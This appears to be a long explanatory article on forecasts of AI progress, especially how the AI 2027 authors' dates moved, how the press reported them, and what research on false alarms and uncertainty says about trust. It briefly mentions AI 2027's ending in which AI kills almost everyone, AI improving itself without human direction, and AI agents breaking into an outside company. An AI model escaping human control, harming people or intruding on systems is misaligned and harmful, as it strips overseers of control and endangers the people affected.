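Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made timing part of his case without relying on a detailed forecast. In a speech that his office published on 30 November 2026 as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

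AI that takes over AI research is also the turning point of AI 2027, but the resemblance doesn't show that the scenario influenced Burnham. In their July letter, the employees had said that companies believed they could be close to automating that research. British parliamentarians had been hearing from ControlAI for more than a year, and one had already proposed putting AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, as Burnham now plans to do. He could have taken the idea from any of several advisers or allies.

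Prime Minister Burnham's statement that the tipping point could be "near" conveys urgency but leaves room for him to be wrong by several years. His policy is flexible too. He will seek a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. That order may be sensible, since a British law would have limited reach over companies in America and China. It also means he has not yet asked Parliament to bind the companies that might bring about the tipping point, even though he thinks it could be near.

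## How the AI 2027 forecast moved, and how it was received

By putting a year in the title of *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors left themselves much less room for error than Burnham did with "near". Their estimates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In November 2026 they forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027 after all.

The group publishes dates for several milestones, which are easy to confuse.

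| Milestone | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's definition of AGI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
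| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human |

The difference between the median dates for two milestones can be a misleading estimate of the time between them. In an interview recorded before April 2026, Eli Lifland told AXRP that his medians for an Automated Coder and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years. The wait for the Automated Coder and the wait from then until AGI could both be very long, which makes the median total wait longer than the sum of the two medians.

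The table of forecasts below therefore keeps the milestones apart. Dates are medians unless the entry says otherwise.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier than before | About 1.5 years earlier than before |
| AGI | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the authors) |
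| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| SAR | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

### Later dates in 2025

Lifland was the first to change his forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, his median for AGI went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model. He told AXRP that two outsiders, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, had found real faults in the model, though he still disagreed with titotal about whether such forecasts are worth making. AI 2027 had invited this kind of precise criticism.

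Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029 in August and to 2030 in November, when he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". His earlier changes were larger. The group's rough reconstruction puts his median at 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 when the scenario came out.

### "Proven wrong" in August 2025

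OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to a PhD-level expert in every subject. Technical bugs and the sudden withdrawal of older models spoiled the launch, and many users thought the new model was worse in daily use.

Two of President Trump's advisers took the disappointment as proof that forecasts of imminent AGI were wrong. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo told Obsolete that the advisers' posts were "deranged and/or dishonest".

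GPT-5's launch in 2025 could not have disproved a scenario whose main events happen in 2027. For mid-2025, *AI 2027* had predicted AI agents that were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which is close to how people described GPT-5. The launch was still reasonable evidence that progress might be slower than the group expected, and Sacks and Krishnan would have been justified in saying only that. Kokotajlo moved his own median to a later date that same month.

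Their reaction also shows that warning people about a date is awkward, because people can draw opposite conclusions when the date moves later. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher who worries about catastrophe, told Obsolete's author, "Thank God we have more time". He saw the delay as a better chance to prepare, while the White House advisers took it as a reason to stop worrying.

### The delayed doomsday of January 2026

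At the end of 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and in January newspapers reported it as a delay to doomsday. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner* used nearly the same headline and opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *Inc* wrote that he had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027". In the scenario, the AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and it does so in 2030.

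In its reply, the AI Futures Project listed three kinds of mistake in articles, including implying that the group had been confident a milestone would arrive in 2027 and presenting results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. The model's web page had shown Lifland's assumptions by default, labeled as his. The group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's because he is better known.

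The third mistake was to compare the old most likely year with a new median. The size of the delay in the group's AGI forecast depends on which estimates are compared, counting a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year, then and now | 2027 | About 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median, then and now | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
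| Old most likely year against Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Old most likely year against Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | About 7.5 years |

Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with yet another kind of number, the result of running the group's model once with every input set to its median. The model takes many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI's abilities double. Running it thousands of times with different inputs and taking the middle result can give a noticeably different date.

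The group admitted that it shared the blame. It called the comparison "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A journalist who knew the group's work only from its title would naturally take 2027 as the starting point. The newspapers were also right about the direction, since both authors' medians had moved more than two years later. One reader suggested that the group adopt a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts do. That might prevent some confusion, but not when a headline has room for only one year.

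Lifland has mixed feelings about the title. The scenario got about as much attention as he would have expected in the luckiest 10% of cases, and he thinks many readers correctly took away that AGI "could happen quickly". But he also thinks the title helped make some readers fixate on the exact year, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He can't say how many people would have read the scenario under a title without a year, so it is hard to tell whether the title did more good than harm.

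### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. It scored each numerical prediction by pace, so a measure that improved half as fast as predicted scored 50%. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

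| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench result was worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out and then rose only about a fifth as much as predicted.

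The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. One important grade also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of programming task that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew at 104% of the pace projected in a corrected version of the original model, but at 66% of the pace projected in the graph readers saw in April 2025, which contained an error.

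The 65% grade implies later dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent a year later, at 33 months. At 65% of that speed, these steps would take 32 and 51 months, so AI would take over coding around the end of 2027 and become superintelligent in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

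By July 2026 a preliminary check had raised the grade to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. At 80%, the same arithmetic gives mid-2027 for coding and autumn 2028 for superintelligence, without allowing for a slowdown.

The authors had an interest in a good grade, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so critics can check the calculations. As with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, predicting steady trends correctly is weak evidence for the later chapters, in which AI speeds up its own development.

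### Earlier dates in 2026

In April, the forecast dates for an Automated Coder started to move earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied mainly on the task lengths measured by METR, an independent evaluator. Kokotajlo had thought these lengths were doubling every 5.5 months, or growing about 4.5-fold a year. He now thought they were doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

He also changed his mind about how good AI has to be before a company could do without human programmers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. This removes about one and a half doublings, or six months at the new rate. The change was a judgement about what full automation requires, and another forecaster could have seen the same model and kept the requirement at three years.

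By August the group had found a measure it preferred, called coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's estimates show how the simplest version works:

- AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
- The gain doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.

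Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, November 2027, because he combined this method with two others, one based on task lengths and the other on company revenue.

The starting estimate is uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of four times, which gives September 2027 in the same calculation. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Employees of an AI company, on the other hand, may well overrate its products. Disagreement about how useful AI is today can therefore move the forecast by 20 months.

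Kokotajlo and Lifland gave much wider ranges than that. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both also assumed companies would move as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not prove them wrong.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest change came less than three months later, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 11-week investigation, in which METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

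METR used an internal index that combines many tests into one score. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026) that models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this guess was very uncertain.

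The AI Futures Project needed to know how much AI itself had sped up progress. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

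They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's own model and keep only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

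The methods draw heavily on data about one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All the authors nevertheless concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030, so he must have brought his date for a SAR forward by at least two years in three months.

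Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind this change. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

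The published figures are also open to considerable doubt. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the speed-up is 1.4 and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.3. That would be a much weaker reason to change a forecast. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real research.

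Lifland and colleagues also wrote that if a SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development, preferably across the whole industry and then by international agreement. *AI 2027* had declined to make recommendations, but when the group's forecast returned to 2027, they used the date to argue for a specific and immediate policy.

### Reactions to the return to 2027

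Even people who took the update seriously often thought it went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he wanted plans that would work whether or not it arrived that year. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

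Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for long timelines, debated Kokotajlo later in November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040. Both agreed that either probability was high enough for the world to need a serious plan, and that antagonising China would be a mistake if a treaty might be needed. A legislator could reasonably act on these shared conclusions without deciding who was right about the date.

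The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Washington Post* reported the delay, but it is unclear whether they also reported the return to 2027. No such follow-up has surfaced. Phoenix covered the new forecast within two days, and mentioned the redactions and METR's uncertainty about the 80% figure. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying on social media that he felt fear, sadness and anger. On 19 November Defense One, a trade publication that many defence officials read, published Croxton's report on experts' shorter timelines.

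METR's evidence reached the general news before the forecast based on it did. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, came out on the same day as METR's report. A finding about what a company is doing now may be easier to report than a new probability for a milestone with an unfamiliar name. By contrast, a forecaster who postpones a predicted catastrophe makes a simple and amusing story. Someone who saw only the January headlines could still believe that Kokotajlo expects AGI in the 2030s.

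Officials' reactions are even harder to trace. Burnham gave his speech 20 days after the update, but his warning could have had many other sources.

### The record of other forecasters

Forecasters who expected slower progress have done worse than *AI 2027*. In his review of 18 months of predictions, Todd found that superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

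AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt had predicted something like this in 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

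Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but his ranking isn't an independent check because he takes the 70–90% figure from the group itself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they say will happen in six months tends to take six to 18 months.

A survey for the end of 2025 had more mixed results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed answers from 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

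| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
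| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The last row shows that people immersed in AI safety expected public concern to grow more than it did, even though AI companies' revenue that year reached almost twice what these forecasters had predicted.

Predicting next year's test scores accurately is also poor evidence that a forecaster is right about when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on how quickly scores will rise and still disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks the tests leave out most of what makes a good researcher. The same problem affects the grading of *AI 2027*, since its best-measured predictions are mostly about tests, money and computing power.

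Anthropic's official prediction was even earlier. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, put the chance of this at about 6%. Redwood praised Anthropic for committing to a prediction but wished it had defined its terms and included some predictions for earlier dates that people could check.

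The post therefore proposed a test, which Anthropic's prediction would fail if, by the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to automate any of three things: AI research, remote scientific research at most companies, or the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood expected the prediction to fail clearly, and thought that AI might make research engineers about twice as fast by early 2027. By Kokotajlo's estimate, AI was already doing that for software engineers in August 2026, so Redwood's sceptical forecast may also have been too slow.

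If AI first meets Redwood's test in October 2027, Anthropic's prediction will have missed by a few months, but the year in the title of *AI 2027* will have been right.

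## What a missed forecast does to trust

If 2027 ends without AGI, people who know only the title of AI 2027 will probably count it as a failed prediction, whatever odds its authors gave. Advocates have argued since at least 2023 about how much such a miss would damage their credibility. They fear a cry-wolf effect, in which people who remember a false alarm ignore a later, correct warning.

### The argument among advocates

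Soon after the open letters of 2023, one AI safety advocate warned others that their campaign might have succeeded too early. The writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. Until then, people would enjoy useful products and put up with ordinary harms, and by 2028 the talk of extinction would look silly. Politicians who had repeated it would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached. The writer advised campaigners to say openly that the danger might be decades off, and to work with researchers who study present harms, since those researchers would probably look right in the meantime.

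A reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would sense that more was coming. The writer agreed that this was a strong counter-argument. But another reader expected people who benefited from AI and saw no disaster to accuse the advocates of slowing down something wonderful.

Events have so far supported the hopeful reply. By late 2026 AI agents had broken into an outside company, and most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so nobody has yet seen how the public would react to the long wait the writer feared.

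The accusation of crying wolf came early anyway. In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". An AI safety advocate then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already failed. None of the replies met the advocate's standard, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. The 2023 letters had given no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that year, 5 to 20 years until AI was smarter than people, can't fail before 2043.

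The search did turn up proposals for strict rules on models that later proved harmless. One think tank's 2023 report set the lower limit for a potentially dangerous class of models at 10²³ training operations, a level that existing models had already passed. Asking for caution is different from predicting a disaster, but listeners may not remember the difference, so a campaigner who never gave a date can still seem to have raised a false alarm.

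The advocate said the accusation would be fair if AI able to disempower humanity hadn't emerged within ten years. The advice was to emphasize uncertainty and make fewer specific forecasts. One commenter objected that hedged language rarely leads to urgent political action, and was willing to be called a false prophet if humanity survived. That position is brave, but a missed forecast would also damage the reputations of other advocates, who hadn't agreed to take that risk.

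In mid-2025 *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay for the LessWrong community, proposed that AI safety advocates seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today". It argued that the movement had spent two decades trying to frighten people into action. According to the essay, fear helps people escape a burning house, but if the house is sinking slowly into quicksand, fear leaves them exhausted and still trapped.

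The first person to reply argued that 2028 is too early. Most people the respondent knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would expect an uneventful 2028 and learn little from it. The essay's condition is also vague, as its writer admitted. Since the essay appeared, METR has found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, so 2028 could easily feel very different from 2025 even without AGI. Advocates would then disagree about whether it was time to reconsider. To be useful, the proposal would need to name measurable conditions in advance.

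If AI 2027 doesn't come true, its supporters could also argue that the warning changed what happened, as the essay points out. Warnings sometimes have that effect. Programmers worked for more than a decade on the Y2K bug, which would have made older software misread the year 2000. When little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary, but the programmers could at least point to the code they had repaired. An AI forecaster who used this defence would need similar evidence, such as a treaty that had slowed a company down.

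### How far one miss should lower trust

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the probability the listener heard matters. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sound or alarmist. A sound forecaster's probabilities are accurate. An alarmist gives the same probabilities for events that each have only a 5% chance of happening.

If 100 sound forecasters and 100 alarmists each say that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, the year will pass without AGI for 50 of the sound forecasters and 95 of the alarmists. Only 50 of the 145 who missed were sound, so the listener's trust should fall from 50% to 34%. If she heard "95%" instead, 5 sound forecasters and 95 alarmists would have missed, and her trust should fall to 5%.

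| Chance the listener heard | Trust if AGI doesn't come | Trust if AGI comes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 ÷ (80 + 95) = 46% | 20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 80% |
| 50% | 50 ÷ (50 + 95) = 34% | 50 ÷ (50 + 5) = 91% |
| 95% | 5 ÷ (5 + 95) = 5% | 95 ÷ (95 + 5) = 95% |

A forecaster who believes 50% but lets people hear 95% gains four percentage points of trust if AGI comes and loses 29 if it doesn't. AI 2027 runs this risk. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2028, a listener who heard its forecasters' latest odds of 35–65% should still have between 27% and 41% trust in them, whereas one who took the title as a near-certainty should have almost none.

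By the same method, the argument that visible progress will protect forecasters holds much better for cautious forecasters than for confident ones. Suppose AGI hasn't come but AI has improved dramatically, and the listener thinks this much progress is twice as likely if the forecaster is sound. Her trust in someone who said 50% recovers from 34% to 51%, slightly above where it started, while her trust in someone who said 95% recovers only from 5% to about 10%.

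Repeated misses lower trust further. If the forecaster picks a later year, again says 50%, and misses again, trust falls to 22%, assuming the two outcomes are independent. In reality they wouldn't be, because one mistaken belief about AI could cause both misses.

Real listeners don't calculate like this. They may forget the forecast, dislike the forecaster for other reasons, or decide that any miss proves bad faith. Experiments and records of behaviour can show how people actually respond to false alarms.

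### False alarms about tornadoes

Tornado warnings offer some of the best data, because about three in four American warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

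Ten years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, about 87% of warnings in the respondents' home counties had been false, but respondents estimated 39%. Their estimates didn't correlate with the real rate where they lived, and the real rate didn't predict whether they reported having taken shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having taken these precautions.

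When asked how a false tornado alarm would affect them, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings. They mainly felt relieved and grateful when a tornado did not appear, and being spared damage is an obvious reason to forgive the forecaster.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which matter most, but their method can't show that people died because they had stopped believing the warnings, since places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. Lim and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, which people may remember as better than it was. The other studies Lim and colleagues review also conflict. In one, residents of counties with more false alarms took fewer precautions, even though they didn't know their county's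 rate. In another, fewer false alarms made no significant difference to whether people complied with winter weather warnings.

A cry-wolf effect is therefore possible but far from automatic. It could easily be stronger for AI. People in Alabama know tornadoes are real, so they take a false alarm to mean only that this storm missed. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so if a predicted date passes without one, people may doubt that the danger exists at all. It is also much easier to forgive a false alarm that called for half an hour in a basement than one that called for halting an industry.

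### Whether stated uncertainty protects the forecaster

The worked example suggests that forecasters should make sure people hear their doubts. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested whether this helps when new evidence contradicts a claim (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, with an explanation of why the official couldn't be more precise. Everyone then learned that better research put the figure closer to 40%.

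Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but it fell further among people who had read the confident announcement, leaving them about a third of a standard deviation less trusting than the others. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell more. The cautious official lost less trust even though the true figure was outside the range given in that announcement too.

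The range may not explain the whole difference, because the cautious official also said that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections, while the confident one promised that it would. Still, the situation is close to that of a forecaster who has to change a date, and admitting doubt at the start did the cautious official no measurable harm.

Batteux and colleagues also describe an investment study in which people kept the investment but lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and turned out to be wrong. If AI works the same way, a missed date could reduce trust in the forecaster without making the public less worried about AI. The vaccine result is less reassuring because people lost enthusiasm for the vaccine as well as trust in the official.

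Giving a number instead of a word doesn't seem to protect a forecaster's credibility when an event forecast as likely doesn't happen. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that numbers helped only for low-probability forecasts. A campaigner who says that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 can't count on the percentage to protect her credibility if it doesn't.

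Numbers have a clearer advantage before anyone knows the outcome. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed people statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some versions gave a range as well as the main figure, while others added a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table combines four experiments and compares each version with one that mentioned no uncertainty.

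| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number, in standard deviations | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range of figures | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A sentence saying the figure was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In a further test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate did not affect trust in the number or the statisticians.

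These were facts about the present, and people might judge forecasts differently. To test this, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues showed 2,309 people in Britain either current or projected figures for COVID-19 deaths (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Giving a range had little effect on trust in either case, but describing the uncertainty without numbers could lower trust in both the figures and their source.

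American results were less encouraging. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Kreps and Kriner ran five experiments with more than 6,000 people and found that emphasizing the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections sometimes reduced trust in science. Downplaying it could raise support in the short term, but that benefit might shrink or turn into a loss of trust when the projections were reversed. Campaigners who need to win a vote next month could reasonably draw a different lesson from this than those who need people to listen to them in 2035.

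AI forecasters know some of this research. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, from the group behind several large surveys of AI researchers, says that expressing uncertainty in numbers "is fine" when talking to the public. That is a fair reading of the experiments, but AI forecasts need much wider ranges than a statistic about unemployment. The BBC's range was 3.7% to 4.1%, while Eli Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder spanned more than 40 years. People who accept the BBC's range might still conclude from Lifland's that he doesn't know when an Automated Coder will arrive.

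The results give people who make undated warnings a reason to say more than "nobody knows when", because that phrase resembles the vague sentences that lowered trust. Adding a probability, as Toby Ord's forecast allows, brings the warning closer to the numerical format that did little harm.

### The twelve-year climate deadline

Climate change is the nearest political parallel, because climate campaigners have also tied a global danger to particular years. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Since 2030 was 12 years away, politicians and protesters began to say that the world had 12 years left.

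The slogan changed the meaning of the date. In the IPCC report, 2030 was a point on a path towards a temperature target, and falling short by then would make the target harder to reach. To someone who hears "12 years to climate breakdown", 2030 is the year disaster strikes. If the world looks much the same in 2031, that person may decide that the scientists were wrong or that it is too late to do anything, although neither conclusion follows from the report.

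Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, argued that the IPCC was partly responsible for the deadline slogan because its report had opened the way for it, and that the panel should openly challenge the deadline's credibility. By the same reasoning, AI forecasters would have to correct campaigners and journalists who present a probability as a deadline, even when the exaggeration helps the forecasters' own cause. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it complained about headlines on its revised dates, though by then it was defending its own reputation.

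Other climate writers defended the deadline. *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (Wagner and Samaras, *New York Times*, 2019) said that concrete, realistic deadlines "focus the mind and jump-start action". *dont kill climate deadlines* (HotWhopper blog, 2019) argued that scientists should accept some mockery if the world doesn't end, because the alternative is to be blamed for letting it end. It added that if a deadline passes without action, governments are at fault.

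That last defence works for a deadline, because a deadline is a demand on governments, but it doesn't work for a forecast. If AGI doesn't arrive by the predicted year, the forecaster was wrong or unlucky, and nobody else is to blame.

In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the creation of the Paris Agreement, was the lead author of an essay arguing that emissions had to start falling by 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) reported that emissions had kept rising through 2019 and were set to fall in 2020 only because of the pandemic. The world met the target by accident, and emissions rose again the following year. An accident could also make an AI forecast miss. If a war cut off the supply of advanced chips in 2027, AGI might come years later than expected even if the forecasters had understood the technology perfectly.

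It is too early to judge the 12-year slogan, since 2030 hasn't arrived. If a climate forecast misses its date, scientists can still point to gradual, measurable warming as evidence of the danger. AI forecasters can point to capability tests and incidents, but people disagree much more about what those imply.

### Warning too late or too mildly

Issuing fewer warnings to avoid false alarms can also do harm. One of the tornado studies that Lim and colleagues review found that tornadoes that struck without a warning also lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the service couldn't save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms.

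Finland's public health authorities had the opposite of a cry-wolf problem. Early in the pandemic, according to *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, critics accused the national health institute and the ministry of underestimating COVID-19 and responding too slowly, and some professors and doctors formed a group to demand stronger measures. Officials who had hoped to seem calm and responsible had to defend their competence.

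Experiments suggest that mild wording makes a missed forecast more damaging to trust. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to read a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. Some read that it was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres, some that there was a 20% likelihood, and others read both. The lava then flowed further than that. The volcanologist lost credibility in every case, but lost the most after saying only "unlikely" and the least after giving only the number.

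"Unlikely" draws people's attention to the chance that the event won't happen, so they feel misled when it does. In two further experiments with floods and forest fires, ranges such as 10–30% did about as well as a single figure. The wording made little difference to what people said they would do next, such as evacuate or buy insurance, so using numbers mainly helped the expert's reputation. Even so, a government adviser who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 would be wise to say "20%" rather than "unlikely".

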